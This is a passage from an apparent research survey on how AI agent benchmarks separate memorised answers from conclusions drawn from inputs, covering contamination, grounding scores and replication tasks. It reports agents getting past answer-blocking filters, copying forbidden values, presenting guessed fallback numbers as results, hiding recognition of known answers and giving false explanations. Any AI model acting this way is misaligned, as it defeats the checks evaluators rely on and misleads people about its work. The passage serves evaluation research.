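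### Remembering an answer and finding it published

Another possible reason for the drop is that some BrowseComp answers may be available online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent can come across a page containing both a test question and its answer. One source of such pages is Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. Chen and colleagues cite the paper as showing that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, had leaked there alone.

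An agent that copies such an answer from a page has not hallucinated, because the page is one of its inputs, supports the answer, and caused the agent to give it. The answer would pass both a support check and a use test, although the agent skipped the work the benchmark was supposed to measure.

Recall and copying from the web therefore need separate tests. Running a model without tools shows only what it can answer from memory. Blocking pages that contain the answers prevents copying, but the model can still recall them. A fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus can keep out leaked answers, but GPT-5 still gave a quarter of the benchmark's answers from memory.

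### Health questions with the published answer blocked

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built SciConBench, the benchmark in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, from published reviews, so they had to deal with answers that were already public. By October 2026 it contained 9,214 questions, all drawn from Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess the studies on a medical question and write a conclusion. A language model turns each review's stated objective into a question, and the experts' conclusion serves as the reference answer.

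A program divides the agent's conclusion and the reference into single facts. A judge model then labels each of the agent's facts as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision is calculated as:

precision = (share of facts supported) × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

Recall is the share of the reference facts that the agent's conclusion covers. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. For example, if an agent states 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, the agent's precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers 4 of 10 reference facts, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.42.

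Precision here depends on whether the agent's facts appear in the review, not on whether they are true or supported by what the agent read. It falls when an agent reads a sound clinical trial that the review left out and reports the result accurately, and it rises when the agent remembers a fact that is in the review, even if nothing the agent read supports that fact.

Deciding whether a review supports a fact is difficult even for doctors. Two doctors agreed with each other on 69% of precision labels and 83% of recall labels. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the individual doctors about as often, averaging 70% and 85%.

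The judge's accuracy may be somewhat overstated. Jung and colleagues tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and chose the best using the same facts they used to report its accuracy. For precision, the winner's macro-F1 was 0.837. Changing only its temperature, which controls randomness, lowered this to 0.743 or 0.728. With only 123 facts in the test, some of the winner's advantage could be luck.

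To prevent copying, the researchers filtered what the agents' tools returned. The filter removed Cochrane's websites, search results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their headings, web pages that mentioned either, and results published after the review. In a sample of 150 tool outputs, the filter caught every copy of the reviews but missed a few indirect sources, such as news coverage.

Blocking lowered the F1 of every system in the main test, by between 0.020 and 0.172. The best score with blocking was 0.337, from OpenAI's o3-deep-research, which had scored 0.508 when it could reach the Cochrane reviews. The agents often retrieved these reviews despite instructions not to use them. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate evidence, since about 7% of what the filter removed in the sample was harmless.

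### What blocking leaves in place

Blocking a review stops the agent from retrieving its answer, but the model may have memorised that answer in training. To limit this, Jung and colleagues used 268 reviews published after the training cutoffs of the models in their main test. Those models could not have memorised the reviews, but their training data could still have covered the older studies behind them or earlier versions of the reviews.

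The scores without tools suggest that this knowledge goes a long way.

| System | F1 without tools | F1 with unrestricted search | F1 with the review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

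With the review blocked, none of the five models tested both with and without tools scored much higher than it had without them, and two scored lower. A score of about 0.3 with the review blocked is therefore weak evidence that a model can draw conclusions from studies it finds, because the same model can get a similar score from memory. DeepSeek and GLM may have seen some of the reviews in training, since their developers don't publish when the training data ends.

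Searching changed what the models wrote. Claude's recall rose from 0.270 without tools to 0.329 with the review blocked, but its precision fell from 0.464 to 0.350. It covered more of the experts' conclusions but also added more facts that were not in the reviews. Some of those facts could be true and supported by the studies Claude read, but they would still lower its precision under this scoring method.

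The researchers also read 20 records of agents' work and found that 18 showed problems in how the agents combined evidence. Some agents reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Jung and colleagues call these fabricated, but a number missing from the sources could also be a correct one the model remembered. Telling the two apart would require checking each number against the medical literature.

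In one case, memory helped an agent get around the filter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro remembered the digital identifier of a blocked review and used it to request the text from another database. The researchers then closed this route. A test without tools would not have revealed the problem, because a model can remember a review's identifier without remembering its conclusion.

### Models released since mid-2026

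BrowseComp scores have risen sharply since the *LiveBrowseComp* tests. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%. OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, ran its own tests in August 2026 and measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with its best search configuration.

These models are very good at producing the answers, but the questions have been public since 2025, and the scores don't show how many the models could have answered without searching.

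An agent that remembers the answers to a benchmark's questions keeps that advantage when the same questions are used with different documents. *CORE* (2026), a paper on managing long searches, used all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and also tested agents on questions from that benchmark with a collection of 553 million documents. The larger collection makes the evidence harder to find, but the answers an agent may remember are the same.

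Progress on SciConBench has been slower. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models with the source reviews blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1, 0.411, and the other six, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These results come from 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.337.

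Some of the 185 reviews may also have been published before the newest models finished training. Without no-tool scores for the same models, we can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol is better at combining evidence or simply has more medical knowledge from training.

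## What happens when agents analyse data or repeat published research?

Designers of data-analysis benchmarks often take the reference answers from published papers. The agent receives the data from a paper's study, analyses them and gets credit if its conclusion matches the paper's. If the paper was in the model's training data, the agent can give the right conclusion whatever its analysis found.

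An agent may not even need to have read the paper to answer correctly, because it can make an informed guess, inferring a likely answer from the question and general knowledge. Suppose the patient table contains unpublished hospital records, and the question is whether lung cancer is more common among the smokers. Any model can guess that it is, even though none can have seen these records before. New data therefore prevent recall of the published result but still allow informed guessing when the result is what people in the field would expect.

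### A circuit the model had read about

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent to explain parts of a neural network. Researchers who do this look for circuits, small sets of components that together perform one task. In the best-known example, the language model GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". The circuit for this task has 18 attention heads, components that move information between words. The paper that first described the circuit sorts these heads into six groups by what they do.

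The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and the list of components in a known circuit. For each component, it looked at experimental results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. In one kind of experiment, it replaced a component's output with that component's output on a different sentence to see how the prediction changed. After the agent described every component, Claude grouped those with similar roles. GPT-5, the judge model, then matched each description to one of the explanations in the original paper.

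Across six published circuits, the agent's results looked competitive with those of human researchers. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the "Mary and John" circuit, it listed the heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. It put at least 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups and wrongly added two others to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, so it may have known which explanation belonged to which head.

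The agent's work gave little sign of this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's. It also got some heads wrong, although it could list their roles when asked. One description did use "name mover", a term the original paper coined for one group of heads, but it came from a simpler system in which Claude did not choose its own experiments. A reader who looked only for copied wording or suspiciously perfect answers would probably have missed the problem.

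### Guessing a published explanation

Claude did not say that it knew the findings for the other circuits, but it could often guess them. In one task, a model reads a list such as "the apple is in box C, the cat is in box D" and must name what is in a particular box. Without running experiments, Claude proposed an algorithm similar to the published one. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have documented only a few such behaviours, so there are few plausible answers.

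Another of their tasks is even easier to guess. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model has to continue with a number above 32. The published explanation divides the components into two groups. Eight attention heads find the starting year, and four feed-forward layers favour later years. An agent could sort all 12 components correctly by knowing only which are heads and which are layers. Matching descriptions to explanations at random would succeed half the time on this task, and 14% to 33% of the time on the other five.

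An agent that follows its data also loses marks when the published explanation is wrong or incomplete. One paper describes an attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 other texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that recalled the published label would have scored better than one that reported its own results.

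### Adding noise to the experiments

To test whether Claude was using its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with a randomly shuffled copy:

noisy result = (1 − *α*) × original result + *α* × shuffled result

The results are intact at *α* = 0 and meaningless at *α* = 1. If Claude had relied only on memory, its accuracy on the "Mary and John" circuit would have been the same at every value of *α*. Its accuracy changed little up to *α* = 0.7 but fell substantially above that.

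The accuracy at *α* below 0.7 is hard to interpret. Suppose a head directs 90% of its attention to the correct name and almost none to any other word. At *α* = 0.7, the correct name keeps about 27%, and a random word gets about 63%. An agent could still find the pattern by comparing prompts, because the correct name would recur while the random word would vary. Or it could recognise the circuit and fill in the rest from memory.

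The fall above 0.7 shows that Claude was not simply reciting the paper, but not how much memory contributed when the results were clean. In the value-substitution experiments, models often followed an altered passage even when they knew the original value. Claude may likewise have followed bad data despite knowing the circuit.

The simpler system gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results, asked for an explanation in a single pass, and did about as well as the agent, which had made 6,382 tool calls. The agent's extra experiments may have added little because Claude already knew the answers, or because the fixed results contained enough evidence. The comparison doesn't clearly support either explanation.

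### Scoring without the published explanation

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't use published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's output. Each head has one part that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each part separately and measure the change in the model's next-word predictions. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is:

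distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD<sub>KQ</sub> + √JSD<sub>OV</sub>)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ. A silhouette score (from −1 to 1) then measures whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups.

On five circuits, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to match the published ones more closely.

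This avoids relying on a possibly mistaken answer key, but an agent that recited the published groups would still get the score those groups earn. The method also checks only which heads belong together, not whether the agent has described their function correctly. Its main advantage is that researchers can use it on circuits that nobody has explained yet, where the agent has no published answer to recall.

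Another approach is to check whether an agent's code produces the results in its report. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system for this because reviewers can't verify empirical research from a paper's text alone. They also note that agents repeating published research may rely on memorised conclusions. In their system, one agent reruns the experiments without seeing the report, and another compares the results. In one replication, the reported correlation was 0.66, but the rerun produced 0.72. The original agent had calculated its figure from only some of the examples.

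The system agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of judgements across 30 research projects, ten of them by humans. Versions that could not run the code agreed on only about 45%. Three of the paper's authors served as the reviewers, and one person reviewed each project. Rerunning code is a strong check of whether the evidence supports a conclusion, but it doesn't test whether the agent used that evidence to reach it. An agent that already knew the conclusion and then ran sound code would pass.

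### Astrophysics papers with the numbers hidden

Precise numerical answers are much harder to guess. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 astrophysics papers with their data and asked them to reproduce 111 results. The researchers removed from each paper the values that would reveal the answers. An answer counts as correct only if every number in it falls within a tolerance that the original paper's authors set.

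In one task, the agent has to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. In another, it has to find three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses and give an interval for each, nine numbers in all. An agent that remembered roughly where the peaks are would probably still fail.

Ye and colleagues estimated memorisation by removing the models' tools for running code and requiring a best guess for every task. Accuracy ranged from 1.8% to 8.3%, depending on the model and whether it used extended reasoning. The researchers concluded that leakage was not a concern, but cautioned that these rates are not a strict upper limit.

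The rates are low, but so are the scores they might have inflated. The table uses the higher of each model's two guessing rates.

| Model | Score with code | Correct guesses without code | Guesses relative to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.1% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 5.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19% | 8.1% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 2.5% | 14% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% | 52% |
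| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% | 57% |

GPT-5 and o3 are two points apart in the first column. If they could not compute any of the answers they could guess, GPT-5 would still have 15.5 points and o3 only 7.7.

That is the worst case, and the true effect is probably smaller. The test forced models to guess on every task, but in the main runs o3 submitted answers to only 76% of tasks and o4-mini to 61%. Ye and colleagues also found no evidence of guessing in their final runs. A model might also work out some answers from the rest of the paper without running code, so a correct guess isn't necessarily one the model memorised.

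In earlier runs, some agents wrote code with a "best-guess fallback", a number to report if the calculation failed. If that number is correct and the agent presents it as a result, it is an unfaithful but factual hallucination, because the analysis didn't produce it. The researchers found that a judge model could catch most of these cases by reading the record of the agent's work.

When Ye and colleagues left the key values visible in the papers, some agents raised their scores by 15–20% or more by copying them. The agents often did this after several failed attempts, although the instructions prohibited it. An ordinary support check would pass these values, just as it would pass answers copied from web pages. Detecting them requires the stricter rule for data analysis, which is that the agent's code and its output must establish the result.

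### Social-science claims with the original data

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science. For each study, Claude Opus 4.7 received a claim, a dataset and the full paper, and wrote code to test the claim. The researchers told it not to copy the paper's statistics. They compared effect sizes using Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations.

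The agent produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. It reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of them, and its effect size was within 0.05 of the original in 24%.

The 80% figure is weak evidence of sound analysis. The claims came from the papers' own findings, so an agent could match nearly all of them by always answering "the data support the claim", without opening a dataset. Matching an effect size to within 0.05 is much harder.

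All the studies date from 2009 to 2018, so the models could have read them in training. To check for this, Holtdirk and colleagues gave the model each paper's reference and claim, but no data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published value. The main results were largely robust to this test. The test would also flag lucky or informed guesses, so it is a fairly cautious check for recall.

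Copying from the paper doesn't seem to explain the matches either. The agent matched the original effect size in 24% of studies when it had the full paper and 22% when it had only the abstract.

For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the agent received data from a later attempt to replicate the finding. Such attempts often find weaker effects. An agent that relied on memory would have reported the original effect size whichever data it received. In 82 studies that mostly had their original data, the agent matched the original effect size 40% of the time. The overall figures imply a rate of only about 9% for the other 87, which relied more on replication data. This is good evidence that the data affected the agent's answers, although the two groups of studies may also differ in other ways.

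The researchers acknowledge that training could still have helped indirectly. A model that has read about a study may choose the right variables more easily, even if it can't recall the result. That might also be why removing the methods section didn't change the 24%, although Holtdirk and colleagues think the claim and the dataset's structure were enough to guide the analysis.

### When the data contradict expectations

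If the data agree with what a model expects, a correct conclusion could come from the data or from the expectation. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) therefore included 14 dossiers of biological evidence that conflict with textbook expectations. They asked each model what it expected before showing it the evidence, and counted a dossier towards that model's score only if the evidence contradicted its answer. Otherwise, a model that knew nothing about the subject could get credit for overcoming an expectation it never had.

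Six of the dossiers contain surprising results from real data. In one, a mutation places a large amino acid in the tightly packed core of a protein. Textbooks suggest this should make the protein less stable, but the measurements show it became more stable.

In the other eight, the researchers altered the data and recalculated the related statistics to match. One involves TMPRSS15, a gene that cells can normally live without. In the altered data, disabling it appears to kill them.

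If an agent ignored the evidence and insisted that cells can live without TMPRSS15, its claim would be unfaithful but factual, because it contradicts the dossier but is true of real cells. Insisting that the mutation weakened the protein would be both unfaithful and false.

The table compares each model's overall score on the hypothesis tasks with how often it followed the conflicting evidence and proposed a hypothesis. The overall score also covers eight unsurprising dossiers. The counts were calculated from the published percentages and exclusions.

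| Model | Overall hypothesis score | Followed conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8 | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.1 | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Kimi K3 | 69.1 | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 63.1 | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0 | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.0 | 5 of 14 (36%) |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, but it declined to propose a hypothesis in each of these cases and so never followed the conflicting evidence. The scoring gives partial credit for a well-justified refusal.

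Across the eight models, agents followed the evidence in 50 of 108 cases, proposed nothing in 45, and proposed a hypothesis that did not follow the evidence in the remaining 13 (12%). Agents therefore probably returned to a prior belief much less often than they refused to commit to a hypothesis.

The refusals also don't show that a model evaluated the evidence well. In a separate part of the benchmark, Astra correctly accepted only one of eight sound datasets, and the eight models together accepted 19 of 64. Astra's caution also varied by subject, and in a small extension on nuclear decay it accepted evidence that contradicted its expectations.

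An agent that follows surprising evidence may still claim more than the evidence shows when explaining it. In one dossier, a gene called DUSP4 is nearly silent although it carries a chemical mark typical of active genes. DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed that a second, repressive mark at the same place was overriding the first. This is a known pattern in biology and may be the right explanation, but the repressive mark had been measured across a much wider region, so the data did not show that the two marks overlapped. After reviewer models flagged this, DeepSeek presented the mechanism as a possibility and proposed an experiment to test it.

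### Correct results with false explanations

DeepSeek's first explanation went beyond its data but could have been true. Agents also defend explanations that their own data contradict. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and found it in 7 of 28 runs, 4 by Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 by Gemini 2.5 models.

The agents used a physics simulation in which particles pass a light detector embedded in ice. They had to find out whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One measure that works is the share of photons arriving soon after the first:

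*f*(*W*) = (photons arriving less than *W* after the first) ÷ (all photons detected)

With *W* set to one nanosecond and the detector 10 metres away, this share averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, so muons produce the sharper initial burst.

Three Claude agents with no hints counted photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration, rather than in a fixed time. At 10 metres, the measure was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separates the particles well. The agents attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper initial burst, which is the opposite of the truth.

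The real reason was that a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. In an electron event, a few of the many photons are likely to arrive very late, which stretches the event's duration and puts most of the others in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produce about four photons, the difference disappeared.

In another run, the prompt included a false statement about which particle has more early photons. The agent checked the data and correctly rejected the statement. It then chose a different measure and justified the choice by claiming that muon photons spread over 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own results gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

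Unlike true but unsupported claims, these explanations are false and contradict the data. Suppose an agent correctly reports more lung cancer among the smokers in a patient table. If it adds that tobacco smoke damages DNA, the explanation is true, but the table contains nothing about DNA. If it says instead that the smokers are older, the explanation is false, because the table's age column shows that they are younger. An answer score that checks only the comparison between smokers and non-smokers would miss both problems.

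Eulig proposes a test for false explanations. An evaluator turns the explanation into a prediction about conditions that the agent did not use to justify it, such as a different distance from the detector, and checks the prediction against existing data or a new simulation. The test flagged four of the seven cases. Detecting the other three required recalculating a measure already known to work, which would not be possible for a new problem. Together the two checks caught all seven cases, but this may not hold elsewhere, because Eulig classified the runs alone and designed both checks afterwards.

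The prediction test would not catch a true explanation that the agent had remembered, because the explanation's predictions would come true. But if the agent ran the test itself before writing its report, the explanation would have some support, since the agent's inputs would include the new result.

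## How can a benchmark reward only conclusions drawn from the inputs?

Suppose an agent correctly reports that lung cancer is more common among the smokers in a patient table, then adds that the risk rises with years of smoking, which is true but doesn't follow from the table. Researchers disagree about how much, if at all, a grader should penalize the added claim, partly because they have different readers in mind.

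### Should a true addition lose marks?

The argument against penalizing true additions is that they often help readers. Readers of a plain-language summary of a drug trial may need to know what the drug normally treats, even if the original paper takes this for granted. *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of such summaries, considers correct additions less risky than errors that reverse a finding, and says they take less expertise to fix. Cao and colleagues and Maynez and colleagues defended background facts in news summaries for similar reasons, and Bao and colleagues labelled such additions "benign".

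A penalty can also make answers worse. If an agent loses marks for every unsupported sentence, it can protect its score by writing less, as the model in *Copying Is Not Grounding* did.

The argument for penalizing unsupported additions, even true ones, is that the reader can't check them, and that adding facts from memory produces falsehoods when the model's memory is wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) illustrates both problems. In one example, a retrieved text lists the side effects of aspirin, and the answer adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, which is true but not in the text. In another, a user asks whether a company's Business plan includes single sign-on, and the model wrongly answers yes, although the retrieved list of features doesn't mention it. A reader who saw only the two answers would have no reason to trust one more than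 the other.

Some questions are about what a particular source says, which makes an answer from memory harder to defend. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, describe an agent that had to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout. It replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition tied to stress and emotional exhaustion. But the agent had reached only a page of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout". The statement appeared nowhere on its screen, so the agent had not found it, even if WebMD does say this somewhere.

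Much of the disagreement disappears if the agent says where an addition comes from. For example, it can write "The table does not record how long anyone smoked, but other research shows that the risk rises with time," which gives the reader the fact without presenting it as a finding from the table. A benchmark can allow sentences like this and still penalize additions that don't state their source.

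### Penalise, ignore or report separately

A benchmark can penalise true additions, ignore them, or report them separately. The table applies each rule to the two 20-claim reports from the earlier discussion of support scores, adding one point for each supported claim and subtracting one for each penalised claim. The last row shows what each report contains.

| Rule for true additions | First report | Second report |
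|---|---|---|
| Penalise | 12 | 12 |
| Ignore | 15 | 12 |
| Report separately | 16 supported, 3 true additions, 1 false | 16 supported, 0 true additions, 4 false |

Penalising every unsupported claim is the simplest rule to apply because it only requires checking whether the inputs support each claim, but it gives a well-known medical fact the same penalty as an invented one. Ignoring true additions also requires checking whether each unsupported claim is true, and the final score doesn't show how many true additions there were. Reporting true additions separately requires both the support check and the truth check, and keeps the results of both.

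The best choice depends on the task. A summary for the general public is meant to help people understand an event, so it makes sense for the benchmark to ignore true background when scoring. An audit is meant to determine what particular records show, so a benchmark for auditors should penalise any claim the records don't establish. In open research, an agent can look for evidence anywhere, and a true claim without a source may be a useful lead. Reporting such claims separately lets the reader see which ones still need a source.

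Cheng and colleagues use different rules within one set of benchmarks. Their FACTS Grounding test requires responses to be supported by a supplied document. FACTS Multimodal, which asks questions about images, is more lenient. A response passes if it covers the facts that annotators marked as essential and doesn't contradict their notes, the image or common knowledge. For example, one question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. A response could add a true remark about the locomotive's history and still pass.

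Averaging scores from such different tests can hide the one that matters for a particular use. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall FACTS score, 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.1, because of its results on the search and memory tests. But on the grounding test, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 74.2% to 69.0%, and only that test is relevant to someone choosing a model to audit patient records.

### Scoring the answer and its support together

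Joint scoring credits an answer only if it is both correct and grounded. Nam and colleagues do this in stages. For each task *t*, *s*(*t*) is 1 if the answer appears to complete the task, *e*(*t*) is 1 if the agent saw the necessary evidence, and *g*(*t*) is 1 if that evidence supports the answer's main claims. Otherwise, each is 0. Their strictest score is the average of the product over all tasks:

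grounded success rate = average of *s*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) × *g*(*t*)

They also report the averages of *s*(*t*) and of *s*(*t*) × *e*(*t*). The difference is the share of tasks in which the agent gave a good answer without seeing the evidence for it. *EVIDENT* has 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites, and people listed the evidence each one requires. When two annotators independently wrote these lists for 50 tasks, they agreed on 48.

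Other benchmarks use similar rules. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, uses a judge model to check first whether an answer is correct, then whether the agent's submitted evidence supports it. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the causes of data errors, flags a correct answer with too little evidence as a "lucky guess".

Joint scores can change which system looks best. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that help agents remember long conversations. The "memories" are stored records of past conversations, which the model receives as inputs, not knowledge it learned in training. The researchers measured answer accuracy on 1,540 questions. For a sample of 240, a judge model also checked every factual claim in four systems' answers against the original conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote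 all the answers.

| System | Correct answers | Correct and fully grounded | Claims per answer | Grounded, counting only core claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMem | 91.4% | 73.2% | 2.73 | 79.3% |
| MemR³ | 83.8% | 58.9% | 5.75 | 75.8% |
| SimpleMem | 81.2% | 73.6% | 2.38 | 82.3% |
| NEMORI | 80.7% | 55.4% | 4.90 | 76.7% |

QEMem, the researchers' own system, leads SimpleMem by about ten points on accuracy, but the two are level on the joint score. MemR³ is slightly more accurate than SimpleMem but almost 15 points lower on the joint score.

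Much of this gap comes from the length of the answers. An answer counts as fully grounded only if all of its checkable claims have support, so every extra claim is another chance to fail. If each claim independently had a 92% chance of being supported, an answer with 2.38 claims would pass about 82% of the time and one with 5.75 claims about 62%. The actual rates, including incorrect answers, were 82.3% for SimpleMem and 66.4% for MemR³. When the judge considered only the claims that made up the answer itself, the differences between systems were no longer statistically significant. A benchmark that uses joint scoring needs a rule for whether a correct answer fails because of one unsupported aside.

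The gap between the first two columns is also not a count of true but unsupported claims, because the additions in the longer answers often included wrong dates or facts about the wrong person. The judge itself was wrong in nine of the 29 disputed cases that the researchers inspected by hand.

### Correct answers without evidence in a video game

*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tested whether agents could support what they knew with their own experience. The agents played *Outer Wilds*, a game about exploring a small solar system that resets every 22 minutes, so players keep only what they have learned. After each of eight rounds, the agent answered 164 questions about the game's world, citing for each answer the recorded frames and the location where it had learned the fact. Each answer was judged against a reference, and the cited frames were judged separately, without the reference.

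After eight rounds, the agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol answered 44 questions correctly, but the two judge models rated only 26 and 30 of these answers as grounded. The agent may have known some of the remaining answers from training, because people have written about the game online, or it may have cited the wrong frames. The judges also had no reference pictures of the game's characters, so they could rate a correct answer as ungrounded if the frames showed a character without naming it.

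The unusually strict scoring rule gives one point for a correct and grounded answer, subtracts one for a correct but ungrounded answer, and gives zero for a wrong or missing answer. The agent therefore scores higher for a false answer than for a true one it can't support, which would be a bad incentive for an agent that writes medical reports.

The rule also makes progress hard to see, as the counts for the first and last rounds show.

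| | Correct | Grounded | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol as judge, round 1 | 24 | 18 | 7.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol as judge, round 8 | 44 | 26 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon as judge, round 1 | 24 | 19 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon as judge, round 8 | 44 | 30 | 9.8 |

Both judges found more grounded answers in the last round than in the first, but ungrounded answers also increased, so the score fell under one judge and rose under the other. Reporting the two counts separately would avoid this confusion.

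The judges almost always agreed on which answers were correct, but their agreement on whether a correct answer was grounded varied by agent. It was high for the GPT-6.1 Sol agent (92.4%, kappa 0.83) and low for an agent built on Gemini 4 Argon (61.8%, kappa 0.29). The Gemini agent often cited frames recorded while it was moving, so its stated position didn't match the first frame, and the judges treated such mismatches differently. In round seven, its score was −3.0 under one judge and 5.5 under the other. Yu and Tian ran each agent only once and did not compare the judges with people.

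### Making the support check more reliable

A judge model can't assess grounding if it is given only the answer. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent had to find out whether a colleague had created a particular page in a company's internal wiki. The agent replied that no such page existed. Two judge models given only the question and the reply scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85. The agent had never searched the places where the page could have been, so a program that checked the record of its work gave it zero.

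The form of the evidence also affects how well a judge model can check an answer. In *EVIDENT*, the judge first lists the text and visual details in the agent's screenshots and then compares the answer with this list. Its verdicts matched human ones in 89% to 97% of cases, compared with 58% to 72% when it worked directly from the screenshots.

Some benchmarks do not use judge models. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates each question from a set of formal facts and rules, so a program can calculate the correct answer and the records needed to derive it. In one example, an agent has to count how many of Vera's business trips are outside her home country. No record gives the number, so the agent has to combine where Vera is based, each trip's city and each city's country, and notice that someone cancelled one hotel and booked another in a different city. The answer is two, and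 deriving it takes nine of the eleven records.

An answer counts towards "witnessed accuracy" if it is correct, at least half of its citations are relevant, and the citations cover at least half of a minimal set of records that establishes the answer. The scoring is exactly repeatable but lenient. An agent could pass the question about Vera by citing five of the nine records, even though those five are not enough to derive the answer.

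No joint score based on citations shows that the agent used the evidence it cites, as Yu and Tian acknowledge about their own benchmark. An agent could answer from memory, then find a source that supports the answer, and still pass all the checks described here. To rule this out, designers have to build tasks that the agent can't answer from memory.

### Fresh facts

The most direct approach is to ask about things that happened after the models were trained, as *LiveBrowseComp* and SciConBench do. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. One AI agent searches the web for facts that became available after 1 January 2026 and turns them into questions. Another discards facts it can't confirm and older facts that are too well known. A third looks for shortcuts in the reasoning. The benchmark has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Some steps in a question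 may depend on older facts, but the final answer has to be new.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% of the English questions with search tools and 9.0% without them. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without. Opus 4.8 may have seen some pages from early 2026 in training, but DeepSeek-V3.2, which dates from 2025, still answered 6.3% of the English questions and 10.3% of the Chinese ones without tools. Some answers must therefore be possible to guess or to work out from older facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the questions, which may have made them easier for it to guess.

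Questions about recent facts take a lot of computing time to build, and the facts don't stay recent. Building the 800 questions took about 40,000 hours of processor time, or 50 hours per question, and Wang and colleagues plan to replace outdated ones only once a year. When people checked 400 of the questions, they found that 87.8% had accurate evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, because it scores only final answers.

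This protection wears off quickly, as older benchmarks show. MuSiQue, released in 2021, was designed so that its questions could not be answered without the accompanying text. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26% on them without any text, on a measure that gives partial credit.

### Invented worlds

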